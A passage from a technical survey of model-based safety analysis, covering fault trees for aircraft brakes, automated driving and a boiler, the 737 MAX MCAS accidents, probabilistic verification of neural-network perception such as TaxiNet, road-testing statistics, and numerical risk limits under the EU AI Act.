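| All wheels lock without a command | 0 | 0 | At least 0 |
| One wheel brakes without a command | 9 | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The zero in the third row is only a lower bound, because the tool found no cause with up to five faults but did not finish searching larger sets. For the last row, AIR6110 requires undetected braking of one wheel during take-off to be "extremely improbable", which in aviation usually means 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The model's figure is five orders of magnitude higher. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model leaves out the phase of flight and the aircraft's speed, but someone would still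 have to close the gap before using the model to approve the brakes.

The most useful finding came before any probabilities were calculated. In the second design, the accumulator was on the wrong side of the selector valve, so a fault in the accumulator could apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports this problem only for the third design. Its fictional engineers therefore compared the cost of the second and third designs without noticing that both had the same flaw.

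The second and third designs also had identical fault trees, although one has two separate control computers and the other has a single computer with two channels. Both have the same nominal redundancy, but a fire or leak could disable two channels in one box more easily than two boxes in different places. The model doesn't include locations, and Bozzano and colleagues left the analysis of such failures for later.

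How much the researchers could analyse depended on the search method. Checking the final design without faults took 57 minutes with decision diagrams and less than three with a solver. A third method, which took 31 seconds, gives each component a contract, for example that a valve lets pressure through exactly when it has pressure at its inlet and receives a command. The tool first checks that the contracts together guarantee the system's requirements, then checks each component separately. For the simplest design, however, contracts took 24 minutes and the solver took one. Fault trees generated from contracts can also include combinations of faults that aren't dangerous, and the researchers had no way to calculate how many.

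### Backup paths for automated driving

Dynamic fault trees can express the order of failures, which mattered in the backup system. A priority AND gate requires failures in a particular order, and a spare gate activates a backup when the component in use fails. A tool translates the tree into a Markov chain to calculate the probabilities.

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, used dynamic fault trees to compare designs for automated driving. The researchers, from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, chose the failure rates for illustration, so the results don't describe BMW's cars. In every design, the system perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the steering, brakes and engine. One design does all three tasks on three parallel paths and takes a vote. Another has a normal path and a simpler safety path that takes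 over if the normal one leaves a safe range. A third has a main path that detects its own hardware failures and a fallback path. For 10,000 hours of operation, they calculated:

| Design | Dangerous failure | Loss of full function | Mean time to dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three paths and a vote | 1.58% | No reduced mode | 86,000 hours |
| Normal path and safety path | 1.02% | 5.17% | 342,000 hours |
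| Main path and fallback path | 1.02% | 1.58% | 285,000 hours |

The two designs with a backup path are equally safe over this period, but the one with a safety path leaves drivers with reduced function more than three times as often. A single hazard probability would not have shown this difference. Both designs have about 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸ for car hardware at the highest integrity level.

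A second backup path would not close this gap, because in both designs about 98% or more of the dangerous failures happen without a period of reduced function first. For example, the system needs all four of its actuators, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over 10,000 hours, actuator failures have a 0.4% chance of causing a system failure, about two fifths of the total.

The two largest models show state explosion. A tree with 266 elements produced 194,433 states in 25 seconds, and one with 305 elements produced 3.9 million in ten and a half minutes. When Ghadhab and colleagues accepted an error of 3%, the tool needed only 325,000 of the 3.9 million states and finished in 22 seconds.

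They also assumed that the functions themselves have no systematic faults. In the model, the perception software stops working when its computer fails, but it never overlooks a pedestrian. The model is therefore suitable for deciding how to distribute software among computers, but not for calculating the probability of a collision.

### A boiler's shutdown program

At a gas-fired power plant, a safety program has to shut off the gas if the water in a boiler falls too low. Three sensors measure the water level and two measure pressure, which the program uses to correct the level readings. It closes the gas valves if two of the three corrected levels are too low. This is one of 34 protective functions in the program, which has more than 2,170 connected blocks.

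*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the program itself instead of a simplified model. Its tool starts at the dangerous output, here leaving the gas on, and works backwards block by block. For example, if a block averages two inputs and the result is too high, at least one input must be too high. The tool found nine combinations of sensor readings that would leave the gas on when the water is low. The researchers exported these to two fault-tree tools and added the computer and the valves.

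Using the same component data, one tool gave a probability of 1.88 × 10⁻³ that the protection would fail on demand, and the other gave 1.0 × 10⁻³. Jahanian and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tools approximate the effect of failures that appear in several cut sets. The published figures show that the failure responsible is the first pressure sensor reading too high without signalling a fault, which distorts the correction of every level reading. The program uses this sensor in preference to the second, so this failure alone disables the protection, with a probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. But the list of cut sets contains it three times, once with each pair of working level sensors. The first tool effectively added all three entries, which gives 1.31 × 10⁻³. Counting the failure once and adding 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the rest of the system gives the second tool's result of 1.0 × 10⁻³.

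The difference could affect the design, because the lower result is right at the limit for SIL 3 and the higher one is clearly in SIL 2. An engineer might also miss that one sensor is a single point of failure, because each of its entries in the list has three parts.

### Aviation guidance

Civil aircraft manufacturers usually follow ARP4761, SAE's 1996 guidelines for safety assessment. According to Bozzano and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts ARP4761 and its companion on development, ARP4754A, as means of showing compliance. Manufacturers may propose other means. In December 2023, SAE published a revision, ARP4761A, that includes an appendix on model-based safety analysis. Manufacturers can now refer to a common description of the method, as they can for fault trees and Markov analysis. The appendix doesn't certify any tool or model, and a manufacturer still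 has to justify that its model represents the aircraft.

Guidance for one industry has not produced a common practice. In *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, Shefa and Topcu (2025) reviewed attempts to build safety analysis into design models, most of which dealt with FMEA, and found no generally accepted framework. Where the design model and the safety analysis remain separate, engineers still copy information between them by hand.

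### How engineers check a model

The checker produces an exact result even if the model leaves out a failure mode, gives one the wrong effect or describes the surroundings incorrectly. Engineers can detect some of these errors by first analysing the model without failures. Such checks revealed the misplaced accumulator. Experts can also read the generated fault trees and point out anything that seems wrong. Bozzano and colleagues relied on brake specialists in this way, because AIR6110 left out much of what its readers were supposed to know.

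Comparing the results of two tools is a limited test. Jahanian and colleagues built a separate reference model in a commercial program, and its result matched the 1.88 × 10⁻³ from one of their tools. When they changed the program's approximation method, the result matched the 1.0 × 10⁻³ from the other. Agreement therefore showed that two tools had used the same formula, but not that the formula was right. Even a correct formula would not reveal a missing failure mode.

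Different teams may also build different models of the same system. In a European project, seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reported large differences in how often the teams expected the same accidents, but good agreement on which accidents would be serious. The teams did not use model checkers, which would have removed some errors of logic. But analysts who use a model checker still have to choose the failure rates and decide which events to include.

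In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) extend the criticism to quantitative risk assessment in general, arguing that there is not enough evidence that it is fit for its purpose. In their view, blaming failures on badly done assessments, as defenders often do, helps only if someone can recognise a bad assessment before the accident. They collected known flaws from the literature and from peer reviews so that reviewers could look for them. An assessment with none of these flaws may still give a wrong estimate of the risk.

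As with the false alarms at the Elbe tunnel, engineers could at least check the more frequent events in a model. If the failure rates in the automated driving study were real, about 52 of 1,000 cars with a safety path would lose full function over 10,000 hours each, compared with about 16 of 1,000 cars with a fallback path. An operator could count these losses, and a large discrepancy would discredit the model. Even if the counts agreed, the dangerous failures that bypass the reduced mode would remain untested.

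Researchers even disagree about what belongs to the discipline. Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, concluded that every such method must include describing component faults, choosing a modelling language, building the safety model and analysing it. They excluded the identification of hazards and their causes, because this depends on experts, and models can only help to organise the results. They also excluded human error, because requiring it would disqualify many well-known methods that don't specify how to model it. This is a sensible way to define the discipline as it exists, but it is no reason to leave people out of a safety analysis. Sun and colleagues note that in aircraft certification, specialists in human factors and in system safety still mostly work in parallel.

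### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the wing's angle to the airflow became too large. It did this by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

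On the first aircraft, operated by Lion Air, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as specified and moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

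Boeing's safety assessment classified unintended MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement and correct it. According to the Indonesian report, this classification meant that Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis with a fault tree. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined the assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The accident crews had to deal with all of this at once.

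A whole-system model could have exposed the hazard, but only if it included the right details. It would have to include a sensor failure in which the reading is too high, because a sensor that gave no reading would not activate MCAS. It would also have to represent MCAS activating repeatedly, the stabiliser's position and the aircraft's speed. The hazard would have to be defined as a stabiliser position that the pilots can no longer counter with the control column. The model would also need the other warnings caused by the same sensor and a crew that can react late, briefly or not at all. A checker could then find a run in which MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, the crew moves it back by only 1.5, and the difference accumulates with every cycle.

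The result would depend on how the modeller treated the crew, just as the Elbe tunnel result depended on how slow drivers were treated. If the model assumes that pilots always respond correctly within a few seconds, the wrong sensor reading is harmless. If a late response counts as a fault, the minimal critical set contains the sensor and the crew. If a late response counts as normal behaviour under several simultaneous warnings, the set contains only the sensor. This last result would have ruled out the design without any probabilities, because no single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophic hazard, as Bozzano and colleagues note.

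Probabilities would have made the assumption about the crew easier to see. Suppose a sensor reads dangerously high once in 100,000 flight hours. The probability of a crash would stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if fewer than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. If one in ten failed, the probability would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit. The true proportion would have to come from tests in which ordinary pilots faced a faulty sensor and all the resulting warnings, because no model can supply it.

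After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event, so a single wrong reading should no longer set it off. The Safety Board recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure affect the pilots' response.

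## Neural networks as components of the modelled system: 2017 to 2026

When Ghadhab and colleagues compared designs for automated driving in 2017, they assumed that the perception software worked perfectly until its computer failed. In a real car this software is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on labelled images, adjusting the numbers until its outputs match the labels well enough, rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. The trained network still overlooks some pedestrians, even when every part of the car works.

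These errors are systematic, like the axle counter's failure on a train with 256 axles, but they are far more frequent, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. They also depend on light, weather and distance, so an error rate measured on one set of test images applies only to that mixture of conditions. The errors also cluster, because a camera takes many images a second, and if low sun hides a pedestrian in one of them, it probably hides the pedestrian in the next.

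### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

The car industry has separate standards for broken equipment and for equipment that works but isn't good enough. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software deviate from their specified behaviour. Developers give each function an integrity level from A to D, depending on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where a failure could cause harm, and how well a driver could control the result. If a camera stops sending images, that is a malfunction under this standard. It is harder to classify a neural network's failure to detect a cyclist at dusk when the network ran as trained, because nobody specified the correct output for that image.

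ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written for such cases. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do, and it becomes dangerous under a triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that detects too few obstacles. In the cyclist example, the insufficiency is the network's weakness with low contrast, and the triggering condition is dusk. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable.

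Zeller (2022), in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)*, extended component fault trees to cover both standards by including "deficiencies" alongside ordinary failures. Each deficiency combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. Zeller, who works at Siemens, tried the method on a small rover with ultrasonic sensors and a camera. A neural network detects pedestrians in the camera images, and another component combines its results with the ultrasonic readings. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. In such a tree, a minimal cut set for a collision could contain an ultrasonic sensor that gives no reading and a network that fails to detect people against low sun. The analysis showed where the rover lacked protection, but not how probable a collision was. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 presentation of the case, Zeller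 says there was no approach yet for quantifying deficiencies.

The tree would need a probability for each triggering condition and a record of which deficiencies share it. An average error rate for each network wouldn't be enough, because two cameras that face the same low sun can miss the same pedestrian, just as separately written programs fail together on hard inputs.

Some analysts have instead given perception software a constant failure rate, as if it were hardware. Kölbl and Leue did so in 2018 in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, using QuantUM, a tool that turns engineers' design diagrams into a model for PRISM and presents the causes of a hazard as a fault tree. They compared two designs for a self-driving car. In both, a main computer and a backup computer each perceive the surroundings and plan a path, and a selection program decides which path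 the car follows. The selection program runs on a separate, highly reliable computer in the first design and on the backup computer in the second. The probability of losing control during a one-hour drive was 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the first design and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the second. The second figure is higher because a single fault in the backup computer can disable the selection program. Detecting more hardware faults and handling errors better would lower it to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸.

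Kölbl and Leue's analysis is a useful comparison of where to run the software, but it contains almost no information about perception. They assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴ perception errors per hour and explicitly left out the behaviour of neural networks. In the better design, perception errors cause a loss of control only if the main and backup perception programs both fail. If one error in a hundred had a cause that affected both programs, such as fog, these shared errors alone would occur 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is 76 times the total they calculated.

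### TaxiNet: from test images to a hazard probability

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer straight on, left or right. The two hazards are that the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line, or that it has turned more than 35 degrees away from the line.

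A model checker can't explore every image a camera might take, and the network has 24 layers of calculations. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of errors. They divided the taxiway into five zones (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the aircraft's heading into three (straight, left and right). Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known. The researchers ran the network on all of them and counted its answers. For the heading, they obtained:

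| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Such a table is called a confusion matrix. To get a probability, the researchers divided each count by the total for its row:

α(s, s′) = C(s, s′) / Σ C(s, ·)

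Here s is the true state, s′ is the state the network reports, C(s, s′) is the number of images with this combination, and the sum covers the whole row. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network therefore has a probability of 4,748 / 7,035, or 0.675, of reporting the heading correctly. The researchers made a second table for the position and entered both in a Markov chain as transition probabilities. In each control step, the network reports a position and heading according to the tables, the controller chooses a command based on the report, and the aircraft moves according to the command and its true state.

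This makes the model a closed loop, because a wrong report changes where the aircraft is when the camera takes its next image. Anyone can calculate the first three steps by hand from the published tables and control rules. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. The controller should steer straight on, but it does so with a probability of only 61%. It turns right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network often reports that the aircraft is pointing left. From there, two more wrong commands take the aircraft off the taxiway:

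| Step | True state | Wrong command | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centre, pointing straight | Turn right | 26.6% |
| 2 | Right of centre, pointing right | Straight on | 19.9% |
| 3 | Far right, pointing right | Straight on | 17.2% |

The product is 0.0091. The corresponding path to the left adds less than 0.0001, because the network recognises a heading to the left much more reliably. So the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three control steps is about 0.9%, although nothing has broken. PRISM can do the same calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

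The tables grow with the number of zones and headings, not with the size of the network, so the method also works for much larger networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues had used the idea before in DeepDECS, which designs controllers by searching for one that meets the safety requirements despite the network's known errors. In the TaxiNet study, the controller is already fixed.

The 0.9% applies to a very simple model, which ignores the aircraft's speed, treats a zone 3.2 metres wide as a single position, and assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. A finer model might give a much lower figure. The comparison of headings is more trustworthy, and it shows developers that they should train the network on more images of aircraft pointing right.

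The network never reported "right" in the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so the PRISM model gives this error a probability of zero. By the formula for failure-free tests, its true probability could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network doesn't mistake a position left of the centre line for one on the right or vice versa, but their table lists eight images with this mistake, four in each direction.

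Their analysis also assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in use, and that the mix of images won't change. The Markov chain draws the network's error afresh at each step, regardless of whether the network has just made one. This is the least plausible part of the model, because the camera photographs almost the same scene many times a second.

### When one miss follows another

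Consider a driverless train whose camera takes ten images a second. A network misses an obstacle in 1% of images. The train can cope with one or two misses in a row, but a third means that it brakes too late. If the misses are independent, the probability that the network misses the obstacle in three given images is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, because whatever hid the obstacle is still there a tenth of a second later. The first miss still has a probability of 0.01, and the calculation becomes

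0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 × 10⁻³

This is 8,100 times higher, although the network's average miss rate is the same. The misses now come in runs of ten images on average, separated by long stretches in which the network detects everything. If the obstacle is in view for 1,000 images, or 100 seconds, the probability of at least one run of three misses is about 0.1% with independent errors and about 55% with clustered ones.

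An accuracy test on shuffled images can't distinguish the two cases. ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to specify a dangerous sequence of misses, but an engineer can easily represent one in a Markov chain by adding to the state whether the network missed the obstacle in the previous image. This is the same correction as for the silent sensors in the backup system, where the result depended on how long each fault lasted. The engineer then needs recordings in their original order to measure how often a miss follows a miss.

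### Putting the conditions into the state

Another remedy is to model whatever causes the errors to cluster. Suppose the train runs through dense fog 1% of the time and the network misses 90% of obstacles in fog but only 0.1% otherwise. Its overall miss rate is again about 1%. If the model's state includes the fog and errors are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of three successive misses is about 0.01 × 0.9³, or 7.3 × 10⁻³, whereas pooling all the test images and treating all errors as independent would give 10⁻⁶.

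In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table of errors for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 621 dark images as "centre, pointing left" and only 499 correctly. In the bright images, it made this mistake 44 times and was right 964 times.

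They then calculated the probability of a hazard for two successive periods of 20 control steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%, and the results are for the least favourable start that this allows:

| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of a hazard |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
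| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is a reasonable average, since the two results would average 29% if half of all journeys were entirely bright and half entirely dark. But it would be useless to an airport deciding when to use the system. With the separate figures, the airport could limit the operating domain (the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work) to daylight. It would then also need a reliable way to tell when the light is no longer good enough.

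In a second case, Watson and colleagues used the type of track segment as the condition, instead of light or weather. They simulated a model racing car that navigates with a laser scanner. The probability of an error was at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. A designer could improve the car's left turns before racing it anticlockwise.

If nobody knows the order of the conditions, Watson and colleagues can still calculate an upper bound. They look for a limit ε on the probability of an error in one period, and a set of starting states for which this limit holds in every condition. The aircraft must also end each period in such a state, provided it hasn't reached a hazard. After k periods in any order, the probability of a hazard is then at most

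1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet in changing light, the limit ε is 0.306, so the bound is 52% after two periods and 97% after ten, which is correct but of little use. For the racing car on a straight track, ε is zero for most reasonable starting positions, so the bound stays at zero however long the track is.

All this assumes that an expert has identified the conditions that matter and collected images for each. The images for bright and dark conditions may not include a wet taxiway that reflects the lights. Within each condition, the model still treats errors as independent, but a tyre mark that looks like a centre line would cause a run of errors even on a bright day.

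### Intervals in place of single probabilities

The entries in a table of errors come from a limited number of images. If a network misses an obstacle in 10 of 1,000 images, the best estimate of its miss rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true probability of a hazard could therefore be well above the one PRISM calculates from the 1% estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts for TaxiNet into a confidence interval for the hazard. FACT could analyse only the first few control steps within two hours. Even for those steps, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the test images, although a comparison on a smaller case suggested that this changed the intervals very little.

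Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put confidence intervals into a model of a car that brakes automatically in front of an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bands and calculate an interval for the probability of detection in each. With 20 bands, 95% confidence in the overall result requires 99.75% confidence in each band's interval, because the chances of error add up.

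They then widen the intervals again, because the car is more likely to detect the obstacle at the near end of a band than at the far end. They fit a smooth curve to all the data, read off how much the probability of detection changes across the band, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. In their artificial test case, the probability of detection is 18% at 50 metres and 27% at 45 metres, so the interval for a band between these distances is extended by about 9 percentage points each way. Narrower bands need less of this widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with. PRISM then uses the widened intervals to calculate the lowest and highest possible probabilities of a safe stop.

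For a car that starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the calculated range contained the actual probability of a safe stop for every band width the researchers tried. Without the second widening, the range contained it only for very narrow bands. This test favoured the method, because the proof requires that the fitted curve doesn't underestimate how much detection varies within a band, and in this artificial case the true probabilities followed exactly the type of curve that the researchers fitted. They also tested the method with YOLO11, a real object detector, in a driving simulator and report that the results were conservative there too.

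Confidence intervals account for the uncertainty from a limited number of images but not for clustered errors. In the car's model, the probability of detection depends only on distance, so earlier misses of a badly lit obstacle don't lower the chance of detecting it at the next step. For the driverless train, an engineer who used the upper limit of 1.8% would calculate the probability of three misses in a row as about 6 × 10⁻⁶, less than a thousandth of the result with clustering.

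### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the network while it is in use and intervenes when the network's answer looks unreliable. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet from 5,554 other images. They searched the network's internal values for patterns that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

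The monitor rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images, or 17.9%. On the rest, the network's accuracy was 65.8% for position and 76.0% for heading, compared with 62.4% and 70.0% without the monitor. These gains are modest, but leaving the taxiway takes several errors in succession, so the benefit compounds with each step. By the same three-step calculation as before, the probability of leaving it falls from 0.9% to 0.4%.

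The researchers report that the system very rarely has to abort. Their model treats every new image as an independent attempt, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But ten images taken in quick succession from the same place are almost identical. If each rejection is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or 7%. An aircraft that aborted this often would be safe but of little use, and its operator might be tempted to make the monitor less strict.

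Clustering also affects how much a monitor reduces the hazard probability. Suppose that the driverless train has a monitor that recognises 90% of misses, and that the train brakes as soon as the monitor recognises one. If the monitor's errors are independent from image to image, it overlooks all three misses with probability 0.1³, and the hazard probability falls from 8.1 × 10⁻³ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. If it either recognises a whole run of misses or overlooks the whole run, the hazard probability falls only to 8.1 × 10⁻⁴. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network is more likely to behave in the second way. One that uses radar may do better, as long as the weather doesn't affect both sensors.

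### What driving records can check

The hazard probability of a complete vehicle is an average over everything it may encounter. In the notation of He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, it is

E[f(x)]

where x is a scenario, f(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average weighted by how often each scenario occurs. A developer can estimate this average by running many simulated scenarios and counting the failures. He and colleagues warn that the result may be too low, because the simulated vehicle and its surroundings differ from the real ones. Testing on real roads avoids this problem but costs much more and puts people at risk.

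Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much road testing it would take to show that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

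Driverless taxis have since driven far enough to compare their rates of less severe crashes with those of human drivers. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the taxi operator Waymo, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same cities (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections in which someone was injured (87% to 99%).

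Even the lower end of each interval favours the driverless cars. The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, and the distance was far too short for conclusions about deaths alone. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of causing none. The result also depends on how closely the human drivers' streets, driving hours and crash reporting match Waymo's. It would be stronger if researchers outside the company repeated the analysis with all the data.

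A low crash rate is good evidence about the cars and places it comes from, but weak evidence that a hazard model is correct. The model's table of errors could be too optimistic and its assumptions about braking too pessimistic, and the crash rate it predicts might still match the observed one. A major update to the network also weakens the evidence from miles driven before the update, because a change that improves detection on average can make it worse in some conditions.

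Engineers can check the perception part of the model with much less driving. An hour of recordings with an obstacle in view contains 36,000 images at ten per second, and a network with a 1% miss rate would miss the obstacle in about 360 of them. About four of these misses would directly follow another miss if the errors were independent, compared with about 324 if a miss followed a miss with probability 0.9. One hour could therefore show that an assumption of independence is badly wrong, although it would cover only that hour's light and weather. Someone also has to establish where the obstacle was in each image. A second sensor can do most of this automatically, but some of the network's errors will go undetected if both fail under the same conditions.

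## The case for numerical risk limits in AI regulation: 2021 to 2026

Engineers can measure how often a network misses an obstacle, but somebody also has to decide how many misses are acceptable. For airliners, the authorities have set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators adopted in 2024, requires developers to keep risk acceptable but sets no numerical limit. Some researchers want authorities to set one for each use of AI, and have proposed a sampling test to check whether a system meets it.

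### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the usual definition in engineering. The Act's detailed safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a university place. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval.

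*Article 9*, in the European Commission's version of July 2026, requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The risk that remains, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify by whom.

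A later paragraph comes closer to setting a numerical limit. It requires providers to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but leaves the value of the thresholds open. A company whose program controls the pressure in a gas network could choose one failure per thousand demands or one per ten million, and would have to defend its choice as appropriate.

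The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. The article sets no minimum, so a provider can meet the duty to declare by reporting an accuracy of 90% or 99.9%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

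These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that supporting standards or guidelines were available, and no later than those two dates, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Legislators removed that condition and made the two dates fixed.

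A provider who follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose, can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the Act. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment the same month. Such a standard could turn "an appropriate level" into a number for a particular kind of system, but Articles 9 and 15 do not require this.

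### Aircraft and cars

Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists pilots or works with them. EASA asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a network's performance in tests carries over to new data, but doesn't set one bound for all networks. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications. Since 2019, a joint group of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has also worked on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and approving aircraft products that contain AI. It is a process standard, like DO-178 for conventional software.

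A network has no official failure rate, so an applicant who wants to use one in a critical function must show how the rest of the design keeps the aircraft within the 10⁻⁹ limit.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 as a preliminary standard on AI safety. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and developers use it to derive safety requirements for the AI and argue, with evidence, that the system meets them. They also have to choose the targets. The table adds the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organisations can follow voluntarily:

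| Text | Number it contains | Who chooses the value | What the value applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | None, but tests need a threshold | In practice the provider | The AI system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None, but providers must declare accuracy | The provider | The AI system |
| Guidance for large aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | The aviation authority | One catastrophic failure condition |
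| ISO 26262 | 10⁻⁸ per hour at the highest level | The standard's writers | Random hardware failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | The developer | AI components of a car |
| NIST framework | None | The organisation that uses it | Its own AI systems |

### A limit before the test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage procedure to close this gap. First, a public authority sets an acceptance threshold δ for the failure probability and an input domain ε, the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. For a camera, ε might include glare and a scratched lens. Then a tester draws random inputs from this domain and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

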